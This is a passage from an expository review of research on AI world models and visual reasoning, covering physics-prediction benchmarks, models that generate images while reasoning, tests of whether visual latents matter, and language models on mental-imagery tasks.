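| $\pi_0$-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA was better at the two simpler tasks, but both models without a separate world model were better at the hardest one, so the results do not favour one approach overall. Zholus and colleagues suggest that the other models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training recordings, whereas RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal. For this reason, they treat the comparison only as context. V-JEPA 2's higher score at moving a cup may owe a lot to its two intermediate pictures, which removed most of the need for long-range planning, whereas RoboJEPA had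 only the goal picture.

Zholus and colleagues can turn RoboJEPA's predicted features into video, but only to inspect them. The robot plans without generating images of the future. Planning takes several seconds, even on several processors. *LeWAM* (2026) combines the two approaches in a single JEPA model, which can either output an action directly or first use its learned dynamics to evaluate several possible actions.

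### Measuring surprise at impossible events

A robot that looks again after every movement can succeed with a poor grasp of physics. Researchers therefore often test what a video model has learned about physics with a method borrowed from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. They show the model a possible and an impossible video and measure its prediction error on each. If the model has learned that balls don't pass through bricks, its error should be larger on a video in which a ball does.

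*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos made for this purpose, in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls straight on or changes course, with or without a brick in its path. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so a model cannot succeed by preferring one kind of motion. In every scene, something also goes out of view for a while, either because an object blocks it or because the camera turns away.

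The researchers asked vision-language models whether each video was plausible, and measured prediction errors for the others. Guessing would give 50%:

| | Original IntPhys (simple scenes) | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (vision-language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
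| People | – | 96.4% |

The scores in simple scenes are evidence that predicting video can teach a model something about physics, since nobody had taught these models any rules. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) likewise reports that video JEPAs passed earlier tests, while pixel generators and vision-language models stayed near chance. But little of this ability carried over to more realistic scenes, where V-JEPA's score fell from 98% to 54%. The models may have failed more because of limited memory than because of a poor grasp of physics, since objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 and the predictive models process only short stretches of video at a time. The table also covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

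A correct score can also be misleading, because a model's error might be larger on the impossible video due to an unrelated detail, such as a flickering shadow. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the error is concentrated where and when the impossible event occurs.

Hafner and colleagues tested generalisation more directly, using parts of *Minecraft* that look very different from the ordinary game world. A model that had never seen video of the Nether, an underworld full of lava, predicted scenes there poorly. A second model, which had seen such video but without a record of the players' actions, could still predict the effects of actions there, with 76% to 80% of the accuracy gained by a model that had the full record. Knowledge of the controls therefore carried over to the Nether, but only when the model had seen video of it.

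### Small time steps against one jump

If simulation helps because each step is easy, an image generator should predict better when it advances a scene gradually. In *Chain-of-Time*, Wang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Each model received five frames covering two seconds of a scene, such as a swinging pendulum, a bouncing ball or a set of pulleys, and had to generate the scene two seconds later. It did this in one step, two one-second steps or four half-second steps, using each generated image as input for the next. A separate program then located the object in the image and measured its distance from the true position.

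Smaller steps generally gave more accurate results in seven of the eight kinds of scene compared. Objects in the intermediate images also followed the right kind of path, such as a parabola for the bouncing ball. Errors grew slowly with each step, and adding still more steps brought little further benefit.

Generating four images takes more computation than generating one, which alone could explain the improvement. The researchers therefore let the one-jump method reason in words and choose among several attempts, but the step-by-step method was still more accurate. This is evidence that breaking a prediction into short steps helps, at least over two seconds. It is weaker evidence that the steps have to be images, because a program that wrote down the ball's coordinates every half second might do as well.

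### Small changes that reverse the outcome

A model can get each of the pendulum's positions roughly right with only a rough idea of the physics. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, using situations where a few millimetres change the outcome. In one pair of pictures, a box sits on the edge of a table, just far enough on to stay in the first picture and just far enough off to fall in the second. A video model generates what happens next from each picture and gets credit only if both outcomes are right. A model that guessed would succeed on 25% of pairs, and one that always showed the same outcome would succeed on none.

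The best of 11 current video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, succeeded on 18.3% of the pairs. On the half that came from a physics simulator, no model exceeded 5.3%. The models did worse than guessing because they usually generated the same outcome twice, in 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. Training aimed at physics or robotics made little difference. The scoring was strict, since a video counted as wrong if it was unclear or if the two AI judges disagreed, but further tests support the same conclusion.

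In one of these, the researchers moved the box in three equal steps, of which only the middle one crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their prediction about as often on the other two steps as on the crossing step. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others. In another test, the researchers moved the object gradually through the tipping point. The proportion of "falls" predictions stayed almost flat for the video models but rose in an S-shaped curve for vision-language models. Noisy simulation would also produce a gradual rise, so the flat line is harder to explain as ordinary uncertainty.

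When the researchers then told the video models what should happen, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. This suggests it could draw both a falling box and a stable box quite well, but often could not tell from the picture which one to draw. This is the clearest separation yet between realistic appearance and correct dynamics. Drawing was also a problem, since the model failed on more than a quarter of the pairs even when told the answer.

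Three versions of another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, show that the missing ability was measuring distances. The model succeeded on 87.3% of the realistic pairs when it answered directly from the pictures, and on 93.3% when it could write code to measure distances in the image. With code, it was also right more than 99% of the time on the simulated scenes with gradual changes. A third version also rebuilt the scene in a physics engine and ran the simulation, which took about ten minutes per picture and changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

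Measuring the scene accurately mattered far more than simulating it for these problems, partly because Luo and colleagues chose ones whose outcomes depend on whether a single quantity, such as how far the box overhangs, is above or below a threshold. Once somebody has measured that quantity, a simple rule is enough. Davis and Marcus would expect a rule to work better than simulation here. A collapsing tower of ten blocks or a long series of collisions has no such rule, and would be a better test of whether a physics engine is worth the ten minutes. Luo and colleagues also tested only models that generate video, so their results don't show whether a JEPA model would miss the tipping point too.

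## Models that draw while they reason

In *The Flip Test*, a video model's drawing was its whole answer. Other researchers have tested models that reason in words and draw along the way, as a person might sketch a problem before solving it. Drawing improved the answers in some of these studies and worsened them in others.

### Three ways to add images

Suppose that a red car has to leave a crowded parking lot and other cars are blocking it. A vision-language model can look at a picture of the lot and plan the moves in words. A unified multimodal model can write that car B should back up, draw the lot with car B in its new place, and read its own drawing before it chooses the next move. If $r_i$ is a piece of text and $o_i$ is an image, its reasoning is the sequence

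$$(r_1, o_1), (r_2, o_2), \dots, (r_H, o_H)$$

followed by the answer.

Another design leaves the drawing to a separate program. The vision-language model writes a request, such as "draw a line from the front of the red car in the direction it is facing". An image generator carries out the request and returns the picture to the model as part of the conversation. Developers can use any generator without retraining the model, but the model can only specify the drawing in words.

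A model can also insert a short block of visual latents between passages of text instead of a picture. This takes much less computation than drawing, but it leaves no image that a person could inspect to check the reasoning.

### Puzzles that are easier to picture than to describe

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, created five kinds of puzzle for testing such models:

- Form Board: choose the pieces that exactly fill an outline.
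- Hinge Folding: work out how far to turn each hinge in a chain of shapes so that the chain matches a target.
- Paper Fold: predict where the holes will be when someone folds a sheet, punches it and unfolds it.
- Rush Hour: get the red car out of the parking lot.
- Sliding Puzzle: restore a scrambled photograph by moving one tile at a time.

Each kind has five levels, requiring one to five steps, with 30 puzzles per level. The researchers made the puzzles awkward to put into words. In Rush Hour, for example, the cars stand at odd angles rather than on a grid.

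Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL answered only in text, while Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Emu3.5 redrew the puzzle as they went. At level 5, none of them did better than chance. On Rush Hour, the Gemini models that drew were no better than their text-only counterparts and often worse. Two video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, never did better than chance. Veo cost $3.20 per puzzle, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5. Five people with 30 seconds per puzzle solved over 60% at level 5, though all were PhD students and two had helped run the study. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones exist.

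### Errors in drawing and errors in using a drawing

A model that draws can fail because its drawings are wrong or because it doesn't use them. Zeller and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the models' own images with correct ones. Any rise in accuracy shows how much the wrong drawings had lowered it, and any remaining failures must come from how the model uses the images.

Both causes mattered. With correct images, the two Gemini models did far better than their text-only counterparts on Form Board, but only caught up with them on Hinge Folding and Paper Fold. On the planning puzzles, Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, they did not reliably score above chance even with correct images. The Hinge Folding result is less certain for Gemini 3 Pro Image, which failed to produce the required images for at least half of those puzzles at every level, even after nine attempts.

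The failure on Rush Hour is striking because the correct images show the parking lot after every move of a solution, so a model only has to compare each image with the next and name the car that moved. The success on Form Board is less impressive than it sounds because the images show the right pieces going into the outline. The test measures whether a model can read a solution from a series of pictures, which should be easier than using pictures to find one. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which cannot draw, gained more from the correct images than the models that can, so being able to generate images did not make a model better at using them.

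The researchers also compared the moves that each model proposed in text with the moves that its drawings showed. Even at level 1, for about half of the Rush Hour puzzles that a model solved, only the text or only the images gave a correct solution. The images did better than the text at level 1 and worse from level 2 onwards. On harder puzzles, extra exits appeared in the drawings and cars appeared or disappeared, and these errors compounded as they do in any rollout.

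Finally, the researchers gave the text models an exact description of each Rush Hour puzzle. It listed the size of the lot, the position of the exit, and the centre, length, width and angle of every car, to two decimal places. A person would find this format exhausting, because they would have to use geometry to work out whether two cars will touch. But Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well with it as people did with the picture.

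These models could therefore plan the moves once the description gave them the cars' exact positions. This fits the finding that Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, predicted a box's fall more accurately when it could use code to measure distances in the picture. With the description, the models also did not have to read the positions from a picture, so the car result does not show that words are better than images for planning.

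### Generated images on ordinary visual questions

These puzzles are unusually hard, and drawing might help models more with easier questions. *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University and Meta, used ten tasks, including reading charts, finding small objects in photographs and solving mathematics problems with diagrams. A vision-language model first wrote a short request for a helpful image, without answering the question. An image generator then drew the image, and the model answered using both it and the original.

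The researchers paired each of three fairly small models (Qwen3-VL 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and GLM-4.6V Flash) with each of four image generators, and paired Gemini 3.0 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana. They compared these 13 pairs with the same models answering directly, making 130 comparisons in all. Accuracy fell in 106 of them, and the mean change was a loss of 3.7 percentage points. Gemini, the strongest model, lost the most, an average of 6.9 points.

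The losses were very uneven. On VSTAR, which asks about small objects in high-resolution photographs, accuracy fell by 21 points on average. This task accounts for more than half of the net loss, and without it the mean loss is about 1.7 points. VSTAR is hard for image generators because they redraw the whole picture and can change the detail in question. In one example, the generated image had a large white stool where the photograph had a small blue one.

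The comparison with direct answers has a weakness, because the model with the generator also had to write a request before answering. The researchers therefore ran a matched control on one pair, Qwen3-VL 8B with the generator FLUX.1-Kontext. They kept the question and the request the same and changed only what the model received next:

| What the model received | VSTAR (191 questions) | RoboSpatial-Compatibility (105 questions) |
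|---|---|---|
| No further image | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| A second copy of the original | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| The generated image | 49.7% | 61.0% |

On VSTAR, the generated image changed 28 right answers to wrong and 8 wrong answers to right. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8), which is good evidence that the image itself did harm. On 43 of the questions, the model had requested a close-up. It got 72.1% of these right when the researchers cropped the close-up from the original photograph, and 51.2% when the generator redrew it. With no further image it got 69.8%, one question fewer than with the real close-up, so an accurate image helped only slightly here.

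Drawing seemed to help consistently on only one task, RoboSpatial-Compatibility, which asks whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points, and stayed the same in the other. On questions from the same benchmark about how things are already arranged, accuracy fell in 12 pairs. Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a question about fit concerns an arrangement that does not exist yet, so a drawing of it adds something the photograph lacks.

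The matched control does not confirm this gain, however. The pair tested in the control had gained 8.9 points on this task in the main experiment, but it gained only 1.9 points, or two questions, over writing the request and receiving no image. The confidence interval for that smaller gain runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 8.6. Some of the original gain may have come from working out what to draw.

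The researchers also examined a sample of failures and traced 66% to a poor request, 28% to a faulty image and 6% to the final answer. Failures on charts and VSTAR usually occurred because the generator lost fine details. On spatial and mathematical tasks, the model's request often specified a generic close-up that left out the information it needed. Even after up to ten edits, accuracy on charts and mathematics was below what the model achieved without images. Accuracy did rise from 42.5% to 45.5% on ERQA, a set of questions about robots and their surroundings.

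### Training a model to draw between steps

None of the models in the Princeton and Meta study had special training in reasoning with their own drawings. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, gave a model that training. They used BAGEL, an openly released unified multimodal model, and seven tasks they call VisWorld-Eval. For each task, they prepared worked solutions in different formats. One format left out the intermediate states of the problem, another recorded them in text as coordinates or grids of symbols, and the last showed each state in an image. They trained a version of BAGEL on each format and compared the versions' accuracy.

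The version that drew did best on four tasks:

- predicting the holes in a folded sheet of paper;
- tracking a ball as it bounces off walls;
- following a series of changes to a group of objects;
- working out how a stack of cubes looks from an unseen side.

Among questions about photographs of real scenes, it also did better on those about where the camera was relative to an object or region. On paper folding, it matched the version that wrote down each state, despite training on less than a quarter as many examples.

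The cube task suggests why. Wu and colleagues compared the views the models produced while reasoning with the true views, ignoring colour. Drawn views scored above 50% for correct shape, while views written as grids of symbols scored close to zero. About half of the required views were mirror images of a view the model already had. BAGEL's earlier training presumably included many images of mirrored and rotated objects, but few symbol grids describing them.

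Drawing had no clear benefit in mazes and Sokoban, where a model only has to keep track of one or two positions. In mazes, the version that did not write down its position did slightly better than the others. To find out whether it was tracking its position internally, the researchers replaced every coordinate in its reasoning with a placeholder, then trained a small network to predict the missing coordinates from BAGEL's internal activity at those points. The predictions were almost perfect. They were partly successful even before BAGEL had trained on mazes, but no better than chance for a copy of the network with random settings. As with decoding from brain scans, this shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. But it fits the idea that a system can model a situation without rendering it.

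The researchers also derived a limit on how wrong the final answer can be:

$$E_{\text{answer}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} E(r_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{H} E(o_i)$$

Each $E$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of an ideal reasoner. The first sum covers the text steps, including the answer, and the second covers the records of intermediate states, whether in words or images. A model that records nothing has no errors in the second sum, but its errors in the text steps may be larger. Drawing is worthwhile if it reduces the text errors by more than the errors the drawings add. In a maze, drawing can reduce the text errors only slightly.

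The comparisons are more convincing for paper folding and the cubes than for the bouncing ball and the changing objects. For the ball and the objects, the researchers left out the format that writes down each state, because models are bad at giving exact coordinates. They therefore compared the drawings only with text that did not record the states. Training on the drawings also gave the model correct intermediate states, which might explain part of the gain. For paper folding and the cubes, one of the rival formats did record the states in text. On both tasks, the advantage of drawing remained when the researchers compared BAGEL with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that doesn't generate images. Further training by reinforcement learning improved every format but did not close the gap.

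### Telling a model what to draw

In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) improved performance without training the model. In their system, ReImagin, a vision-language model reasons in text and writes short programs. The programs can crop images, subtract one from another, or send any request to an image generator. The model receives the results and then either continues reasoning or answers.

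The researchers wrote a worked example for each task to show the model what was worth drawing. In one task, dashed lines connect numbers to letters, and the example has the generator redraw the lines as solid. To predict a collision, the model has the generator draw a line showing where a vehicle is heading. To work out a room's layout from two photographs, it has the generator join the photographs and then draw the room from above.

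The table shows the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model and Nano-Banana Pro as the generator. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers disabled the generator, and when they kept it but took away the worked examples:

| Task | Model alone | Full ReImagin | Generator disabled | No worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing dashed lines | 70.7% | 91.0% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
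| Layout of a room | 49.0% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 49.3% |
| Predicting a collision | 60.3% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Finding the missing piece | 37.2% | 42.3% | 36.5% | – |
| Which point is nearer | 91.7% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| Counting partly hidden objects (error; lower is better) | 8.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 12.1 |

The researchers disabled the generator by making it return its input image unchanged. With everything else the same, results got worse on all six tasks. This test isolates the generator's effect better than comparing ReImagin with the model alone, because the full system also has other image tools, the ability to run code and more detailed instructions. On collisions, those extras account for about half of the gain. The test may exaggerate the generator's contribution a little, since the model still had instructions to rely on a drawing it never received. The test sets were also small.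 The missing-piece task had only 26 puzzles, so the drop there amounts to one or two of them.

The last column of the table shows that, without the worked examples, access to the generator barely helped on four tasks and made counting worse. But most of the gains could be recovered without a person writing examples. Gemini proposed and tested 20 sets of instructions for each task, at a cost of about $214, and the best ones raised accuracy on the dashed lines to 87.3%. This search needed practice questions with known answers, so it would be harder to apply to a problem that comes up only once.

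Other methods sometimes did as well as drawing. A rival system with specialised visual tools, including a program for estimating depth, got 98.9% when judging which point was nearer. For the room layouts, ReImagin generated ten images per request and kept the best. When the rival system was given extra computation too, through a majority vote over 20 answers, it matched ReImagin with Qwen-3.5-27B and came close with Gemini, but not with GPT-5. ReImagin cost 16 cents per question, compared with 1 cent for the model alone, and took twice as long.

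### Why the results differ

The studies agree more than their average scores suggest. In the Princeton and Meta study, the models had to decide for themselves what to draw, and most of the failures the researchers examined began with a poor request. ReImagin also gained almost nothing when its model had to decide without guidance. A good strategy, whether a person writes it or a search finds it, seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

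Training also affects whether drawing helps a model. In the Princeton and Meta study, drawing lowered BAGEL's accuracy on eight of ten tasks without special training. In VisWorld-Eval, after BAGEL was trained on worked solutions with images, drawing helped it on most tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a model that can draw and read cannot automatically reason with drawings.

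Better images also help. Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of ReImagin's images by hand and found that 75% matched the model's instructions. The final answer was right 87% of the time when the image matched and 43% when it did not. Some of that difference may arise because questions that are hard to draw are also hard to answer. But on the room layouts, using the best of ten images instead of a single one raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0% with no change to the rest of the reasoning. Poor images can't explain every failure, because the models in MentisOculi often failed even with perfect images.

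How much a drawing can help depends on the task. Drawings helped most when they showed something missing from the input, such as the unfolded sheet or the far side of the cubes. They did harm when the answer depended on a small detail of the original, and made little difference when the model could easily keep track of the situation without them. ReImagin's largest gain came from making dashed lines solid. This is useful, but it only makes an existing picture easier to read, so it is weak evidence that machines need something like mental imagery.

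The choice of baseline can also create or remove a gain. Zeller and colleagues trained a model with visual latents, using a method called Mirage, on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles. At levels 2 and 3, it beat all the models that had not trained on the puzzle. The researchers then trained the same starting model on the same puzzles without latents:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latents | 100% | 96.7% | 50.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
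| Text only | 100% | 93.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 16.7% |

Each level has 30 puzzles, so these differences are one to four puzzles, and they go in both directions. Practice at Rush Hour explains the improvement better than the latents do. With a second method, Latent Sketchpad, the text-only version did at least as well at every level.

### Testing whether visual latents matter

Pylyshyn suspected that the images people experience are by-products that play no part in their thinking. The same could be true of visual latents, and in a machine it is much easier to check, because researchers can change the latents and leave everything else alone. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, did this with four models: Mirage-7B, SkiLa-7B, CoVT-7B and Monet-7B. For each of 100 questions per model, the test works as follows:

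1. The model answers the question, and the researchers record all its text and latents.
2. They delete the latents, swap them for latents from another question, or shuffle their order.
3. They feed the altered record back into the model and measure how probable the model now finds its own original answer.

The effect of a change is

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{altered record}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{original record})$$

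$\Delta$ is about $-0.69$ if deleting the latents halves the probability of the answer, and 0 if the latents play no part in the answer. For comparison, the researchers made the same changes to the text between the blocks of latents. They kept the end of the text, which often states the answer, because deleting it would obviously lower the probability of the answer.

In most cases, changing the latents had little effect, while changing the text lowered the probability of the answer much more. For Mirage, the researchers also plotted each answer's log-probability after the change against its log-probability before, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 suggests that the change had little effect. Deleting the latents gave a slope of 0.87, and deleting the text gave 0.59. For swapping, the slopes were nearly the same, at 0.94 for the latents and 0.92 for the text. A drop that is the same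 for every answer also doesn't change the slope, so this measure can't detect it. The comparison is least fair for Monet, which produces only one block of latents and so has no text between blocks. The researchers instead deleted all of its text, including any statement of the answer.

This test could miss an indirect effect of the latents. They might have shaped the text that followed them, and because the test keeps that text, their original information could still reach the answer after they are changed. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which the model regenerated everything after the changed latents. They used a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained by Mirage's method. Changing its latents altered only 15% to 17% of its answers and did not lower its accuracy. Luo and colleagues cite a separate study, *Imagination helps visual reasoning, but not yet in latent space*,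 which also found that changing visual latents barely affects accuracy.

### Why training allows unused latents

Methods like Mirage train a model in two stages. The worked solutions include helper images, such as a picture of the parking lot after a move. In the first stage, training makes the model's latents $z$ resemble $\hat{z}$, an encoding of the helper image, and also teaches the model to write the right text:

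$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \ell(z, \hat{z}) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the latents and the encoding, and $\gamma$ sets how much the text counts. The second stage drops the first term and keeps only

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p(y \mid q, v, t, z)$$

where $y$ is the text that the model should write, $q$ is the question, $v$ is the original picture and $t$ is the text so far.

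Neither stage requires the model to use $z$. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_1$ rewards latents that resemble an image, even if the model ignores them afterwards, and the text term rewards the right words regardless of how the model produces them. The model computes $z$ from $q$, $v$ and $t$, which are still available when it writes the next words, so it can often do just as well by using them directly. Once it has learned to do this, changes to the latents no longer affect the text error, and training provides no signal for making the latents more useful.

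A model with unused latents can still do better than one without any. Luo and colleagues suggest that the latents give it extra computation before it continues writing, divide its reasoning into clearer steps, or change how it attends to the original picture. Their tests do not show which explanation is right.

### Training the model to depend on its latents

AnchorSim, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for ignoring the latents. At each step of the reasoning, the model predicts the next piece of text twice, once with its earlier latents and once with those latents hidden. Training reduces

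$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(p_{\text{teacher}},\, p_{\text{with}}\big) - \lambda\, D\big(p_{\text{with}},\, p_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much two predictions differ and is 0 if they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards the model when hiding the latents changes its prediction. The training algorithm does not directly adjust the prediction made without latents, so the model can't simply learn to make that one worse.

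On its own, this reward could produce latents that change the text in useless ways. The first term guards against that by training the model to match the predictions of the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that receives the correct answer in advance. With both terms, the latents have to change the text in ways that still lead to the right answer.

After this training, changing the latents altered 29% to 37% of the answers and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, which confirms that the method works as designed. The latents are useful only if they also improve accuracy. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 48.9% and AnchorSim scored 62.4%. But 10.8 points of this 13.5-point gain came from the ordinary training that preceded AnchorSim. About two thirds of those 10.8 points came from a single maze-planning benchmark, where the score rose from 9.3%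 to 74.8%, and the training data included puzzles from the same source.

AnchorSim itself added the remaining 2.7 points. The reward for using the latents seems to have contributed, because on a test of finding small details in photographs, a version trained with both the reward and the teacher scored 4.2 points higher than one trained with the teacher alone. Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly on this one fairly small model, so it is unclear whether larger and newer models would gain as much. They require the latents to carry information from the picture that affects the answer, but not to be convertible into an image, so a list of coordinates could meet the requirement as well as a picture could.

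## Language models on imagery tasks, and what happens inside them

A bad drawing can make a model give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have got the task right. Researchers can avoid this by putting an imagery task entirely into words, so that the model neither reads nor makes a picture. A high score then shows that the model can do the task without producing an image, but not how it represents the shapes internally. To find that out, researchers have to examine or change its internal activity.

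### Shapes built from letters

In *Artificial Phantasia*, Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales extended the task in which people turn a capital D on its side, add a J and recognise an umbrella. They adapted 12 items from the original experiment and wrote 48 new ones that could not have been in the models' training data. One new item begins with two lowercase o's side by side, just touching. A third o goes on top in the centre, and a v goes underneath. Balloons, a bouquet and an ice cream are all reasonable answers.

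One hundred people listened to recorded instructions for 15 items each and answered without drawing. The models received the instructions as text. Another 376 people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the final shape, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). McCarty and Morales also rated every answer, and the final score is the average of the two sets of ratings.

| | Mean score (out of 5) |
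|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly did better than people. The paper says the same of o3, but its own statistics don't support this. With 18 comparisons, chance alone is likely to make one of them look meaningful, so the researchers lowered the usual threshold for a p-value from 0.05 to

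$$\frac{0.05}{18} \approx 0.0028$$

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. For o3 it was 0.0067, which is above the threshold for significance. People also answered "I don't know" in 54 of 1,500 cases, which the models never did, but that is too few to explain the best models' lead.

GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned more before answering. Its score fell from 3.35 at the highest reasoning setting to 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal, although the drop from highest to medium was not statistically reliable. This fits the idea that the model works through the shapes in words, but more reasoning also means more computation, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

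When o3 used an image generator to draw the shape after each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Drawing made no reliable difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts, and an early mistake would carry over into later steps. Training models specifically to use imagery may help. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use visual latents for mental rotation and report gains of 16 to 39 percentage points. The gains shrank sharply when they removed or corrupted the latents.

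### Three explanations of the high scores

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. A model that has never trained on images might reason purely in propositions, using what people have written about the shapes of letters and objects. A model that has trained on images might also reason in propositions, but with visual knowledge that training has converted into a language-like form. Or a model might form something like a picture and inspect it.

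All three explanations lead to the word "umbrella", so a correct answer can't be used to choose between them. This is Anderson's problem that a suitable process can make up for a difference in format. The purely propositional explanation applies only to models without image training, so it can't explain the scores of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, which also accept images. The text-only Qwen 3 did worse than its vision counterpart, Qwen 3 VL, but the difference was not reliable. None of the openly available models matched people, so the study does not show that training on text alone is enough to reach human scores.

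McCarty and Morales doubt that the models form pictures, partly because models are poor at generating images of combined shapes. This argument is weak, since a person who draws badly may still imagine well. The results from people give a stronger reason to doubt that the task tests conscious imagery at all. Participants who reported vivid imagery did no better than others, and the one with the lowest possible vividness score came fifth out of 100.

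The researchers also mention that models might represent layout without appearance, as Phillips suggests people with aphantasia do. Knowing that a dome sits above a hook may be enough to recognise the umbrella.

### New viewpoints and hidden blocks

Language models do less well when they have to imagine a scene from another viewpoint. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described household scenes in words and questioned 13 models about them in eight languages. Excluding one very small model, they all did much worse on questions about viewpoints and directions than on simple facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from about 89% to 23% in English. But in a pilot study, people who had only the text got none of the viewpoint questions right, so the models' failures are weak evidence that they lack an imagery ability that people have. The researchers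 instead attribute the failures to the demands that a written description makes on working memory.

People clearly outperform models when the scene is visible. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) showed people and models pictures of stacked boxes or cans and asked for the total number, including hidden objects needed to support the visible ones. People were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 14.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

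The researchers also asked nine simpler questions about each stack, such as how many columns it has and how many objects are visible, to check whether correct totals came with correct answers about the parts. For example, if a stack has nine visible objects and three hidden ones, someone who miscounts the visible ones as eight and adds the two counts should answer 11. The errors added up in this way in 69.1% of stacks for people, 64.2% for Qwen and 18.6% for Gemini. Even when Gemini answered the questions about visible and hidden objects correctly, its total was right only 48.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people.

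Rim and colleagues conclude that the top models often reach a correct total while failing the simpler questions, but this is based on few successes, since all the models usually got the total wrong. The inconsistency suggests that Gemini did not answer all the questions from a single representation of the stack. But the researchers asked each question separately, so Gemini may have represented the stack differently each time. They also told the models to use as few words as possible, which may have prevented the kind of reasoning that helped GPT-5 with the letters.

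Further tests suggest that the difficulty lay in reading the stack. When the researchers supplied the correct intermediate values, three models' accuracy rose from 14–18% to 77–81%. Part of the gain is due to arithmetic, because the total is the sum of its visible and hidden parts. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained only on totals improved from 2.9% to 40.1%, but never answered the question about hidden objects correctly. It had mostly learned to reply with a total whatever the question was, so its answers do not show what it represented internally. A version trained to work through the parts before answering reached 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 62.6%.

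A model given a tool for making images still has to interpret them, so the tool may not solve the problem. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) connected a model to a program that could display and rotate three-dimensional objects. The model's accuracy on rotation tasks was at most 62.5%, which they attribute partly to its poor sensitivity to depth and motion.

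### A board inside a model that saw only moves

A system can fail because its internal model is wrong or because it uses a good model badly. Researchers have tried to distinguish these causes by looking inside networks that learned a small, fully known world. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves, without giving it any board positions, and it learned to predict legal moves.

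A transformer converts its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them in a series of layers. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and his colleagues trained probes, which are small separate networks, to identify from these numbers whether each square of the Othello board was black, white or empty. The probes did so with high accuracy. The researchers then changed the hidden states to correspond to a different board, and in some situations Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match. The changed predictions are evidence that the network uses the board information, which the probes alone could not show.

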